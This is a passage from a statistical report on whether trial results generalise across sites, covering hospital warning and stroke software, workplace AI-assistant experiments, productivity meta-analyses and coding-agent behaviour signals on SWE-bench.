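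The improvement in care that Zhang and colleagues measured seems too small to explain the difference in vascular events. Hospitals with the software delivered 91.4% of the recommended care steps, compared with 89.8% at the other hospitals. That is about 12 extra steps per 100 patients, and those 100 patients had one fewer vascular event. Few stroke treatments are effective enough to prevent an event with 12 extra uses. The software may have helped in ways that the quality score missed, for example by identifying the cause of the stroke correctly. The hospitals may also have differed to begin with, or the true effect may be nearer the weak end of the interval. Deaths and disability did not differ significantly. The investigators warn, in BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care*, that differences in hospitals' habits and in later outpatient care might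 have affected the findings.

### What must stay the same and what may vary

Implementation science studies how organizations put tested interventions into practice. One of its main problems is how far a site may adapt an intervention before it becomes a different one. To catch the same share of cases with the sepsis model, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. If every hospital used 14, as a strict view of fidelity would require, the intervention would keep its form but its function would change, because the alert would catch a different share of cases at different hospitals.

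Many researchers in the field therefore prefer to fix the core functions and let the form vary. A warning system's function might be to have a clinician with critical care training examine most deteriorating patients within half an hour of the first warning sign. One hospital could do this with a dedicated team and another with a senior nurse on each ward. Fidelity would mean meeting the half-hour target, so a hospital that installed the software exactly as instructed but answered alerts after three hours would fail.

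*Process Evaluation of an Effective Multifaceted Quality Improvement Intervention* describes an Australian stroke program that worked this way. All the hospitals had workshops, data from a national registry and two months of outside support. Each then picked two or three of ten quality measures to improve and wrote its own plan. With this approach, investigators may define the function so loosely that every site complies with it. They can prevent this by registering before the trial which parts are fixed and which may change.

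Two frameworks help researchers record such differences the same way at every site. RE-AIM has five headings: reach (the share of intended patients who get the intervention), effectiveness, adoption (the share of sites or staff who take it up), implementation (which includes fidelity and cost) and maintenance (whether it lasts). *Bhutan's Response Against Increasing Number of Stroke (BRAINS)* used it in three hospitals. After the program started, 54 of 154 stroke patients (35%) were treated in a stroke unit, which limited how much even an excellent unit could improve the average patient's outcome.

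The Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research (CFIR) sorts possible reasons why results differ into five groups: the intervention itself, the outer setting (such as laws and payment rules), the inner setting (such as staffing and culture), the people involved, and the process of introducing the intervention. If all 11 New Jersey hospitals had been described under these headings, a hospital elsewhere could see which ones it resembled. But the framework has dozens of factors, far too many to test with 11 hospitals. Meager had the same problem with seven countries.

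Hybrid designs collect this information during a trial instead of afterward. A type 1 hybrid mainly tests whether the intervention works, but also records how sites carried it out. A type 3 mainly compares ways of introducing the intervention, but also tracks patients' outcomes. The Bhutan study was a type 2, which gives both aims similar weight. A type 2 trial of a warning system would count deaths and log when each alert appeared, who opened it and when somebody reached the patient.

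Rossetti (2024) explains in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, a supplement to the published trial, that CONCERN's protocol allowed a new version of the software every three months, in case nurses changed how they kept records once a model was analyzing them. An interim check at the first health system showed no need for an update, so both health systems used the same version throughout. This made the result easier to interpret, but the trial did not test the updating that hospitals would probably do over several years.

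### Thresholds and response teams

The number of alerts that staff can answer matters as much as the threshold. Suppose two hospitals have the alert rates in the table for Michigan and MetroHealth, and each has a team that can answer alerts in 50 of every 1,000 stays. At MetroHealth's rate, the team could answer nearly all the alerts and would reach almost 60% of sepsis patients. At Michigan's rate, there would be about 190 alerts per 1,000 stays, and the team could answer roughly one in four. If the team could not tell which alerts were real, it would reach about 16% of sepsis patients. The software identifies the same share of cases in both hospitals, but at Michigan's rate it produces too many false alarms for the team to handle.

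Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but it didn't make the remaining ones more accurate. A hospital that adds nurses, raises the threshold or silences repeats changes the intervention, even if Epic's code stays the same.

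RWJBarnabas Health, which runs the New Jersey hospitals, spent several years on such choices. It tried the Deterioration Index at its main academic hospital first, adjusted when and how alerts went out, and trained clinicians. It also had the software automatically notify rapid response teams, the critical care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards. After the system started, the teams attended 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%. The adjusted result implies about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients. If the extra visits alone were responsible, roughly one in four of them would have prevented a death, which seems implausible.

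The researchers also credit staff education and greater awareness. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said that the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". If so, a hospital that buys the index without the team should not expect the same result. The study also can't show that the algorithm was necessary, because training and larger response teams might have saved as many patients with a simple paper checklist. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar benefit from a similar combination, with 16% lower mortality in the 30 days after an alert, but its comparison can't show whether the software was necessary either. To find out, investigators would have to give every site the team and the training and then randomize the software.

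CONCERN came closer to testing the information alone. Hospitals kept their existing rules on when to call for help, and the colored icon did not interrupt anyone. But Rossetti's supplement lists training sessions, pocket cards and posters as part of the intervention. A regulator who pooled CONCERN with the New Jersey study would be averaging the effects of two different interventions, an icon and a reorganized emergency service.

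### Switching hospitals on one at a time

Hospital groups usually install software in stages, as RWJBarnabas did. A stepped-wedge trial uses this staging by randomizing the order of installation. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, planned one because most earlier studies of such systems had compared results before and after installation, and other events during the same period could have distorted those results.

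The stepped-wedge design reduces that problem but has a similar one. Observations without the system come mostly from early periods and observations with it mostly from late ones, so anything that changes over time can look like an effect of the system. In this invented example, the system has no effect, and death rates fall by one point per period at every site for other reasons.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
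|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals A | 10%, off | 9%, on | 8%, on | 7%, on |
| Hospitals B | 10%, off | 9%, off | 8%, on | 7%, on |
| Hospitals C | 10%, off | 9%, off | 8%, off | 7%, on |

The average death rate is 7.7% with the system on and 9.3% with it off, an apparent benefit of 1.7 points. Comparing hospitals within each period removes the error, because in periods 2 and 3 the rates are identical. Analysts do this with a model of the form

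outcome = hospital's usual level + period's level + effect × (1 if on, 0 if off) + chance

The model assumes that each period raises or lowers the outcome by the same amount at every hospital, which is not always true. *Effectiveness of a Quality Improvement Intervention on Reperfusion Treatment* describes a stepped-wedge trial of stroke care in 51 Chinese hospitals, with three six-month periods ending in June 2020. The last period included the first COVID-19 outbreak, which disrupted some regions far more than others. A single adjustment for each period cannot fully correct for this uneven disruption. The basic model also assumes that the system works equally well from the first day. If staff take months to learn whom to call, the model can misestimate the long-run effect.

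In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, a trial of software that detects blocked brain arteries, the software analyzed scans from every hospital from the beginning but sent each hospital no alerts until its planned date. With this design, investigators can compare patients flagged after the alerts began with earlier patients the software would have flagged. RWJBarnabas could have learned much more from its rollout, at little extra cost, by choosing the order of the ten remaining hospitals at random and leaving a few months between them.

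### The case for validating locally

Joseph Futoma and colleagues argued in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* (2020) that a model can be useful because it has learned how one hospital works, and that requiring it to perform equally well everywhere could mean rejecting a model that helps local patients. They wanted developers to ask when, how and why a model works, rather than whether it works in every hospital.

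Ben Van Calster and colleagues made a related argument in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023). Patients differ from place to place, hospitals measure and record things differently, and all of this changes over time, so a good result describes a model's performance in one setting during one period. Alexey Youssef and colleagues drew the practical conclusion in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), proposing that each hospital test a model on its own data before using it and regularly afterward.

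Epic's sepsis model is a very good example of why hospitals should validate locally. Staff at Michigan could not have worked out the right threshold from Emory's results, and the pandemic changed the number of alerts within weeks. Local tests of accuracy are also easy to run and precise. Four months of records at Michigan were enough to estimate the AUC to within about 0.01. And once each hospital tunes the model on its own patients, as the second version allows, an outside study no longer has a single model to validate.

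However, repeated tests become harder to interpret after staff start using the system. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the case it appears to predict. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed after installation, which is somewhat reassuring. When the predicted outcome is death, alerts can instead make the model look less accurate. Suppose that 30 of 100 flagged patients would have died and the response team saves 10. The records then show 20 deaths, and the model seems to have raised more false alarms than it did. If a hospital retuned the model on those records, it would underestimate the risk to such patients.

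Hospitals also need to know more than how accurate a model is. Fosset and colleagues, who are sympathetic to local testing, distinguish three tasks: monitoring the model's performance, monitoring whether patients still seem to benefit, and producing causal evidence that the system changes outcomes. They propose starting a formal study when either kind of monitoring produces a worrying signal. Local validation, as Youssef and colleagues describe it, mainly serves the first task.

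### What one hospital cannot find out alone

A single hospital is usually too small to answer the causal question. Over two and a half years, the 77 Chinese hospitals recorded 736 vascular events within three months of a stroke, an average of fewer than ten each. A hospital randomizing its own patients would need about 350 events to have an 80% chance of detecting the 26% reduction that the trial found. At the trial's pace, that would take around 90 years, which is longer than the software would last.

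Large hospitals and more common outcomes make this easier, but not by enough. If CONCERN cuts deaths by 36%, investigators would need to record about 160 deaths to show it. If it cuts them by 10%, still a worthwhile reduction, they would need about 2,800, six times as many as the whole trial recorded.

A hospital can get some causal evidence from its own alert threshold. Patients who score just above it and just below it are nearly alike, but only the first group triggers an alert, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the response to the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this method, called regression discontinuity, to the Epic Deterioration Index. It measured escalations in care, which are more common than deaths. The method uses only patients near the threshold,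 which further shrinks the sample, and the result may not apply to the sickest patients.

Hospitals that are too small to measure an effect on their own can use partial pooling, which combines their results with those of other hospitals. If the effect of the stroke software varied between hospitals about as much as that of colonoscopy software did between trials (a τ of 0.15 on the log scale), the best estimate for a hospital with ten events would give a weight of only 5% to its own result and 95% to evidence from elsewhere. The hospital's own result would get so little weight because, with so few events, it would reflect chance almost entirely.

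The case for local validation still holds, because local validation and multi-site trials measure different things. A hospital can quickly find out how accurate the model is on its own patients, how many alerts its staff can answer and how soon they reach the bedside, but it has to learn from other hospitals whether all this saves lives. Its local measurements also show which hospitals to learn from. A doctor who reviewed the Chinese trial for McMaster University's rating service expected such software to help most where hospitals often depart from treatment guidelines. If that is right, a stroke unit that already delivers 98% of recommended care should expect less than a 26% reduction. A unit can check how much of the recommended care it delivers in its own records before it buys the software.

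## AI assistants at work: company experiments and pooled studies

Companies can test AI assistants more easily than hospitals can test warning systems, because they can give licenses to randomly chosen employees and their software already records much of the work. By 2026 researchers could pool hundreds of experiments. The average effects are favorable, but they combine very different jobs and measures, and vendors have since replaced most of the tools tested.

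### Three companies and one coding assistant

GitHub Copilot suggests code to programmers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed randomized trials of it at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. The companies tested it in 2022 and 2023, when it mainly completed code as the developer typed. The results are therefore outdated as evidence about coding tools, but they still show how little we can learn about one company from trials at three others.

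The main outcome was the number of completed tasks, measured by pull requests. A pull request is a finished piece of code that a developer submits for colleagues to review.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial period | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
| Developers analyzed | 1,521 | 316 | 3,030 |
| What chance decided | Which people or teams got access | Which people got access | When each team got access |
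| Encouragement | Emails | Emails, training and managers' support | None |
| Tasks per week before the trial | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| Effect of use on completed tasks (standard error) | 27.4% (12.9) | 17.9% (18.7) | 54.0% (42.6) |
| Weight in the pooled result (calculated) | 64% | 30% | 6% |

Many developers with access didn't use the tool. At Microsoft, 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders the following February raised that to 42.5%. Uptake at Accenture leveled off at just over 60%. The trials also had too few untreated developers. Microsoft ended its trial early because people in the comparison group were asking for Copilot, and the manufacturer gave some teams access only six weeks before others.

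Low uptake makes the effect of using a tool hard to estimate. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers offered Copilot completed 3.9% more tasks, with a standard error of 3.8. Judging from the figures, the offer raised use by only about 18 percentage points on average. Dividing by 0.18, as with the colonoscopy devices, gives an effect of about 22% for using Copilot, but the standard error also grows to 22. Cui and colleagues reduced the standard error to 12.9 by including later weeks and giving more weight to weeks when the two groups' use differed most.

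They then pooled the results from the three companies with inverse-variance weights, which is the common-effect model. Copilot raised completed tasks by 26.08% among 4,867 developers, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. This is the effect on developers who started using the tool because their company offered it. In the early weeks at Microsoft and Accenture, the estimated effect of the offer itself was a 4.7% increase in output, with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, so chance could explain the increase. Companies that offered such a tool later could expect more of their developers to use it.

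### What the three results say about a fourth company

The estimates for completed tasks vary less than chance alone would usually produce, although Cui and colleagues write that the estimates "vary significantly". Q is 0.63, compared with an expected 2 if the effect were the same everywhere, so the usual formula puts τ at zero. With only three imprecise results, that estimate is almost uninformative, and the 95% interval for τ runs from zero to about 112 percentage points.

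If the true τ were 20 points and the average gain were 26%, the tool would reduce output at about one company in ten. The Q test would fail to detect differences of that size about four times in five, and the estimate of τ would be zero in roughly 40% of such trials. A prior could stabilize the estimate, as with Meager's seven countries, but here the estimate would depend almost entirely on the prior.

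Including an earlier Accenture trial lowers the pooled gain to 21% and raises the estimate of τ from zero to about 10 points. Accenture started this trial in April 2023 and abandoned it after laying off 42% of the participants. Microsoft then stopped recording some of the data on who used Copilot. Cui and colleagues analyzed the remaining 204 developers in an appendix and estimated that the tool reduced completed tasks by 39%, with a standard error of 37. The missing data are a good reason to leave the trial out of the main result, but it was also the only one of the four with a negative estimate.

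Other outcomes do suggest that the companies differed. With Copilot, developers compiled their code (turned it into a program that runs) 92% more often at Accenture and 23% more often at Microsoft, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The share of compilations that succeeded fell by 17% at Accenture and hardly changed at Microsoft. Some Accenture developers may have been accepting suggestions and compiling them to see whether they worked. Pull requests also differ between the two companies. A mistake at Accenture can break a client's live software, so each request there has to pass several reviews.

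Estimates from the companies' ordinary usage records would have been misleadingly precise. Cui and colleagues compared changes in output between developers who had started using Copilot and those who hadn't, without relying on random assignment, and estimated effects of 8% at Microsoft, 53% at Accenture and 2% at the manufacturer. These estimates have much smaller standard errors, and Q rises to about 28. A regulator who received only these three figures would conclude that Copilot's effect differed greatly between companies. But developers choose when to start using it, perhaps at the beginning of a busy project, and differences in that choice between companies could produce different estimates even if Copilot's effect were the same.

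### Trials that developers no longer want to join

In 2025 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reports that the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterward, they still believed that it had saved them 20%. In an earlier trial with older tools and an easier task, freelancers who all built the same simple web server finished 56% faster with Copilot. The developers, tools and tasks all differed between the two trials, so the results don't show which difference mattered most.

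METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and the latest tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who had taken part in the first study (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but neither includes the 19% slowdown measured a few months earlier. Averaging the old and new results for the returning developers would give an effect close to zero, far from the estimate for either period.

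METR thinks AI probably did speed up developers by late 2025, but it considers these estimates unreliable and is redesigning the study. The experiment missed some developers and tasks for which the gains could be much larger. Developers who depend on AI have little reason to join a trial that may forbid it, or to submit the tasks on which it helps most. This is site-selection bias at the level of people and tasks, and it gets worse as the tool improves.

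Without a comparison group, researchers have to rely on other evidence. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, used 43 weeks of records from 16,223 Microsoft engineers and compared each engineer's weeks with one another. This controls for lasting differences between engineers, but as they point out, a week of heavy Copilot use may just be a busy week in which an engineer does more of everything.

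### Sixty-six firms and very different uptake

Microsoft 365 Copilot summarizes and drafts emails, documents and meeting notes. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, tested it on 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm could buy only 300 licenses and agreed to give at least 50 to workers chosen at random. Microsoft's software recorded how long the workers spent on email, meetings and documents over six months.

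Workers who received a license spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of nearly 12. The reduction was 3.6 hours for those who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks because they had been given a license. Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in meetings. The study measured how people spent their time but had no access to what they wrote, so it cannot show whether they got more done.

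Workers with licenses used Copilot in 6.3% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another, with an average of 41%. A worker's firm explained 26% of the variation in use between workers, compared with 12% for the worker's earlier work habits and less than 5% for industry. Training and management probably account for some of the difference between firms, but the researchers had no data on either. All 66 firms had volunteered to try the product early, so use may vary even more among firms in general.

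Differences in use create differences in effect even if the tool helps every user equally. If the time saved is proportional to weeks of use, each week of use saves about 3.2 hours (1.3/0.41). A license would then save about 12 minutes a week at the firm with the lowest use and 2.4 hours at the firm with the highest. The published figures imply that use varied between firms with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. That alone would give a τ of about half an hour, so a new firm could expect to save between a quarter of an hour and two and a quarter hours per worker a week. The real τ could be larger, because a week of use may save more time in some firms than in others.

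This experiment could have measured τ directly. Every firm had workers with and without licenses, which Hoshino showed to be necessary, and there were 66 firms instead of three. But Dillon and colleagues' main estimates average over the firms. Publishing each firm's effect and standard error, without naming the firms, would be more useful to a regulator than another study of the average.

Random assignment within firms also made it harder for the trial to detect changes that a team has to agree on, such as holding fewer meetings, than changes one person can make alone, such as handling email differently. For the typical worker, only about 12% of close colleagues had a license. Effects were similar for workers with more licensed colleagues, but even in that group, only 37% of colleagues had the tool on average. Detecting team-level changes would require a trial that gives or withholds licenses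 for whole teams or departments.

The effect can also differ within a company. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2026) examined an online retailer that introduced generative AI in seven workflows, covering stages from a customer's first visit to after the sale. The effects on sales ranged from 0% to 16.3%. Some of that range will be chance, but none of it comes from differences between companies. If a second retailer introduced AI only in the two workflows with the largest gains, its average gain would be much larger, even if the tools worked equally well in both companies.

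### Pooling a thousand estimates

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, pooled 45 studies of AI use in work tasks such as coding, customer support and advertising. These include the Copilot trials at the three companies and the Microsoft 365 experiment, so the pooled results do not independently confirm those findings. They could convert the results of 41 studies into percentage changes, which gave 1,161 estimates, an average of 28 per study.

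Estimates from one study are not independent, because researchers often measure the same workers in several ways or compare several groups with the same control group. The design effect, used in cluster trials, measures how much this overlap reduces the information in the estimates. If a study reports five measures whose chance errors have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the five measures provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. An analyst who ignores this will report intervals that are too narrow and give the most weight to the studies that report the most estimates.

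A three-level model deals with the problem by separating differences between studies from differences within them:

yᵢⱼ = μ + uⱼ + vᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here uⱼ is how far study j departs from the overall average, vᵢⱼ is the further departure of its estimate i, and εᵢⱼ is chance error. Coupé and Wu's preferred version also lets the chance errors within a study be correlated. They had to assume the size of that correlation and chose 0.2 because it usually fitted the data best.

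| Method | Average gain in productivity |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all estimates | 26.2% |
| Common effect | 1.5% |
| Random effects, with all estimates independent | 18.9% |
| Three levels | 20.4% |
| Three levels with correlated errors (preferred) | 16.7% |
| Preferred model, adjusted for standard error | 7.4% |
| Preferred model, adjusted for squared standard error | 16.7% |

The common-effect figure is so low because a few very precise estimates near zero received almost all the weight. The common-effect model is clearly wrong here, since I² was 99.9%. About one estimate in six was zero or negative, although chance will explain some of those.

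Coupé and Wu then used meta-regression, which predicts each study's result from its characteristics, to try to explain the differences. They tested whether the study was an experiment, whether it concerned software, whether the tool was ChatGPT, and whether the outcome was the quantity or quality of work. None of the four significantly predicted the percentage gain. The largest difference was between gains in quantity (22.5%) and quality (8.0%), but its standard error was over 10 percentage points. Even a significant result would have been weak evidence about causes, because the studies' characteristics, such as whether they measured quality, were not randomly assigned, even if workers were randomized within each study.

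### Small studies with large gains

The last two rows of the table are attempts to correct for publication bias, which arises when researchers are more likely to publish favorable or statistically significant results. Suppose a tool raises output by 10%, and journals accept only significant gains. Large studies with a standard error of 2 points would nearly all be published, and their results would average 10%. Small studies with a standard error of 10 points would reach significance only when chance inflated their estimates, so the published ones would report larger gains, averaging about 25%.

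Analysts look for this pattern by adding the standard error to the regression:

estimate = β₀ + β₁ × standard error + other terms

The intercept β₀ is the predicted result of a perfectly precise study. In Coupé and Wu's data, β₁ was strongly positive and β₀ was 7.4%. Because the first regression still showed an effect, they followed a common convention and switched to the squared standard error. The second regression showed no significant bias and returned the average to 16.7%, so their headline figure of 17% depends on the second correction. But the first correction fits the data much better by the measure they had used to choose between pooling models, so an average gain of about 7% is at least as defensible.

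Neither figure is certain, because small studies can differ from large ones for reasons other than bias. Many small studies are laboratory experiments on a task that suits AI, while large ones often cover everything a worker does in a week. If that explains the different results, the correction for bias would remove a real difference between tasks.

Companies run experiments to decide what to buy and can keep the results to themselves, which is a further source of bias that these tests may not detect. Peng (2024) registered the three Copilot trials only after the companies had run them. If a fourth company had tested Copilot, disliked the results and said nothing, no registry would have shown that a trial was missing. Regulators could remove much of this bias by requiring vendors to list every customer experiment they know of when it starts.

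### A meta-analysis that updates itself

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents rerun as new studies appear. The agents follow citations from studies already included, select the new ones that qualify and extract their results. The October 2026 run screened 15,495 records and included 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes. The researchers had pre-registered the criteria and main analyses.

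People working with generative AI did better than people working alone, by 0.53 standard deviations (interval 0.45 to 0.61). But in the 54 experiments that also tested AI by itself, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (interval 0.18 to 0.52). A small part of that shortfall is probably an artifact of picking the higher of two noisy scores. When the person and the AI are equally good, this overstates how well either does alone by about 0.08 standard deviations if each score has a standard error of 0.14. The comparison with people working alone matches the effect of giving workers a tool, while the comparison with the better of the two is more relevant to a company that could let the AI do the job alone.

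I² was 92.9% for the first comparison and 93.8% for the second. If the 451 experiments in the first had roughly equal weight, the confidence interval implies that true effects varied with a standard deviation of about 0.8. AI would then make people's work worse in about a quarter of cases, although the average effect is almost certainly positive. By the same reasoning, a person and AI together would do better than either alone in slightly more than a quarter of cases.

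With so many experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found more through meta-regression than Coupé and Wu had. AI helped people more when it was better at the task than they were, when the two divided the work and when the AI explained its output. But the researchers tested each characteristic separately. If explanations are more common in tasks where AI is strong, for example, the benefit attributed to them may come from the AI's strength. They also did not correct for the number of tests. They call these results exploratory and suggest testing them in experiments.

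The checks for publication bias gave conflicting results here too. Smaller experiments reported larger gains from AI help, a pattern unlikely to be due to chance (P < 0.001). But trim-and-fill, which uses asymmetry in the results to estimate how many studies are missing, found none. The collection includes only peer-reviewed papers in English, which makes missing null results more likely.

Automation adds its own errors. A second agent, built on a model from a different company, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. It found no wrong numbers in the results extracted from 30 papers. Even if that agent made no mistakes, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about 10% of all the papers. The researchers did the human checks themselves, and those checks were equally small.

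### When the tool changes between trials

A self-updating average still mixes old tools with new ones, and because peer review takes time, much of its evidence concerns models that few people still use. In a 2024 meta-analysis that covered mostly older kinds of AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI help improved performance by 0.64 standard deviations. The newer figure of 0.53 is no higher, even though the models are far better. This does not show that better models fail to help, because the people, tasks and comparison groups also changed.

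Users also change. In the Copilot trials, the non-randomized comparison suggested a gain of 2% in a developer's first three months with the tool and 11% later, which would fit with learning. The randomized estimates were about 32% for both periods, but were too imprecise to show whether the gain grew with experience. Workers in the comparison group may also start using AI. ChatGPT had been public for nearly a year when the Microsoft 365 experiment began, so some workers without a license were probably using AI anyway.

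Investigators can respond by freezing the version. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching*, which evaluates TrialGPT 2.0, a tool that uses a language model to suggest clinical trials that might suit a patient. They fixed the model, prompts, settings, search method, list of trials and local matching rules before each evaluation on past cases. Under their rule, any substantive change to one of these creates a new version, which needs local revalidation before clinicians use it.

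The rule makes clear what each result applies to, but the sites still differed. Each had its own list of trials and its own matching rules, which clinicians' feedback shaped. In 91% of 188 cases across four of the settings, the tool's top ten suggestions included a trial that clinicians would recommend. But 144 of those cases came from one cancer program, so the pooled figure mostly reflects its results. The search was easier there because the tool had only 17 trials to choose from, compared with 1,871 at another site.

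An AI system can also be frozen only for a limited time. In a live test at a Chicago hospital, the list of trials had to change every week because trials open and close. The main results used GPT-4.1, which its maker may withdraw. Fang and colleagues reran some tests with two newer models and found a similar pattern. Such reruns are an easy way to check accuracy, but they don't show whether the newer models would also cut clinicians' screening time by 55%, as the original did in one experiment, because that depends on how clinicians respond to the output.

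Another approach is to define the intervention by its function and let the software vary. METR's experiments did this by comparing work with and without AI instead of testing one product. The "dynamic deployment" that Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu propose for medicine goes further and evaluates the model, its users and their workflow together while all three keep changing. Defining the intervention by function matches how organizations use AI, and the study doesn't become obsolete when a vendor releases an update. But products with the same function can have different effects. Lobentanzer describes a trial in which 238 doctors used one of two AI note-taking tools or neither. One tool cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% and the other by 1.7%, a gap at the edge of what chance could explain. An average across both tools would hide that difference, and if the tools change quickly, it may also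 be out of date by the time people read it.

Analysts could instead treat time as a further level of the model, with versions differing from one another much as sites do:

effect = average + site's departure + version's departure + chance

For a new site with a new version, the variance between organizations and the variance between versions add. In the insurance example, the standard deviation between organizations (τ) was 3.9 points. If versions also differed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the total standard deviation would be √(15.2 + 9) = 4.9 points. If the average effect across versions stayed at 3 points, the share of organizations that the tool would harm would rise from 22% to about 27%.

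The version's departure from the average across versions is a bigger problem than that small increase suggests, because it affects every site at once. Suppose the sixty organizations in the earlier example, whose average reduction of 3 points had an interval from 1.9 to 4.1, all tested the same version. The interval for the next version's average reduction would be about −5 to 11, because both versions may differ from the average across versions. Adding more organizations that tested the same version would hardly narrow it.

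Few studies provide the data this model needs. Three versions would be too few to estimate well how much versions differ, just as three companies were too few to estimate well how much companies differ. Each version also needs to be tested at several sites, and some sites need to test more than one version. In the Copilot trials, Microsoft finished before the other two companies started, so if its result had differed from theirs, nobody could have told whether the difference came from the company or the software.

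For a regulator with a handful of sites, the most practical choice is probably to freeze the version during each trial and test every major update against the version it replaces. A few organizations would randomly choose which workers get the update first. If the old version cut errors by 3 points compared with no tool, and the new one cuts them by 1 point more, the new version cuts errors by 4 points compared with no tool. With standard errors of 1.8 and 1 for the two results, the standard error of the total is √(1.8² + 1²), or about 2.1. Nobody has to work without AI, which avoids the problem that spoiled METR's follow-up. But the total is right only if the old version would still cut errors by 3 points today, which may not be true if caseworkers have started using other AI tools or have lost skill, as some colonoscopy doctors did.

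## Software agents in 126 configurations: do behavior patterns and rare harms generalize?

The company experiments measured what people got done with AI. Regulators also need to know how an AI agent behaves while it works, and whether it causes harms too rare for a productivity trial to detect. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. Developers want general rules for telling good runs from bad ones, such as that a careful agent tests its changes, but a rule learned from one agent may not hold for another.

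### Treating each agent as a study

In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) did a meta-analysis using logs of 64,380 attempts at SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 problems from real Python projects and uses automatic tests to check whether a fix works. The attempts came from 126 configurations, each combining a language model with one of 43 frameworks. A framework is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and workflow.

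The logs provided 20 signals of behavior. Thirteen are quantities, such as the number of steps or the share of steps that produced an error, and seven are yes-or-no patterns, such as whether the agent ran a test after changing code. For each quantity, Ma and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts within each configuration:

r = P(the successful attempt has the lower value) − P(it has the higher value)

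An r of 0.32 for the number of steps means that a randomly chosen successful attempt takes fewer steps than a randomly chosen failed one about 66% of the time. Each configuration then counted as one study. Seven of the 126 fixed too many or too few problems to be usable, which left 119.

| Signal | Average r | Success went with less of it / more of it | I² | Variance explained by framework / model family |
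|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.320 | 111 / 4 | 91% | 64% / 10% |
| Repeating earlier sequences of actions | 0.263 | 113 / 3 | 90% | 51% / 20% |
| Errors soon followed by another error | 0.046 | 76 / 13 | 45% | 44% / 21% |
| Share of steps spent exploring code | 0.018 | 61 / 44 | 89% | 35% / 16% |
| Share of steps with an error | 0.006 | 47 / 48 | 69% | 36% / 26% |
| Share of steps spent testing | −0.036 | 29 / 55 | 76% | 34% / 32% |

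Ma and colleagues report I² but neither τ nor a prediction interval, though their figures allow rough estimates of both. With about 500 attempts per configuration, r has a standard error of about 0.05, so the I² of 91% for the number of steps implies a τ of about 0.17. The 95% prediction interval for a new configuration then runs from about zero to 0.65. Success will almost always correlate with shorter attempts, but the strength of that correlation is hard to predict.

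The error rate is their main example of a signal that reverses, because success went with fewer errors in 47 configurations and with more errors in 48. They argue that such a split is direct evidence of opposite meanings, even if the individual results are imprecise. That claim is too strong, since chance would also produce an even split if the error rate were unrelated to success in every configuration. The I² of 69% shows that some of the disagreement is real, but τ is only about 0.08. In a typical configuration where errors are a bad sign, the successful attempt has the lower error rate about 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

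Exploration is a better example. Its average is also near zero, but its τ is about 0.15, so reading a lot of code is moderately associated with success in some configurations and with failure in others. Testing after a change, which many programmers would consider good practice everywhere, was associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33.

None of these results shows that changing the behavior would change the outcome. Hard bugs take more steps, and agents are more likely to fail on them, so a limit on steps might only make the agent fail sooner. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could also explain some of the reversals, because each configuration solves a different set of problems. They tried one intervention, which made an agent search for the fault again after an error. The agent fixed 3 of 14 bugs with the change and 2 of 14 without it,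 but the test was too small to be informative.

### Framework or model family

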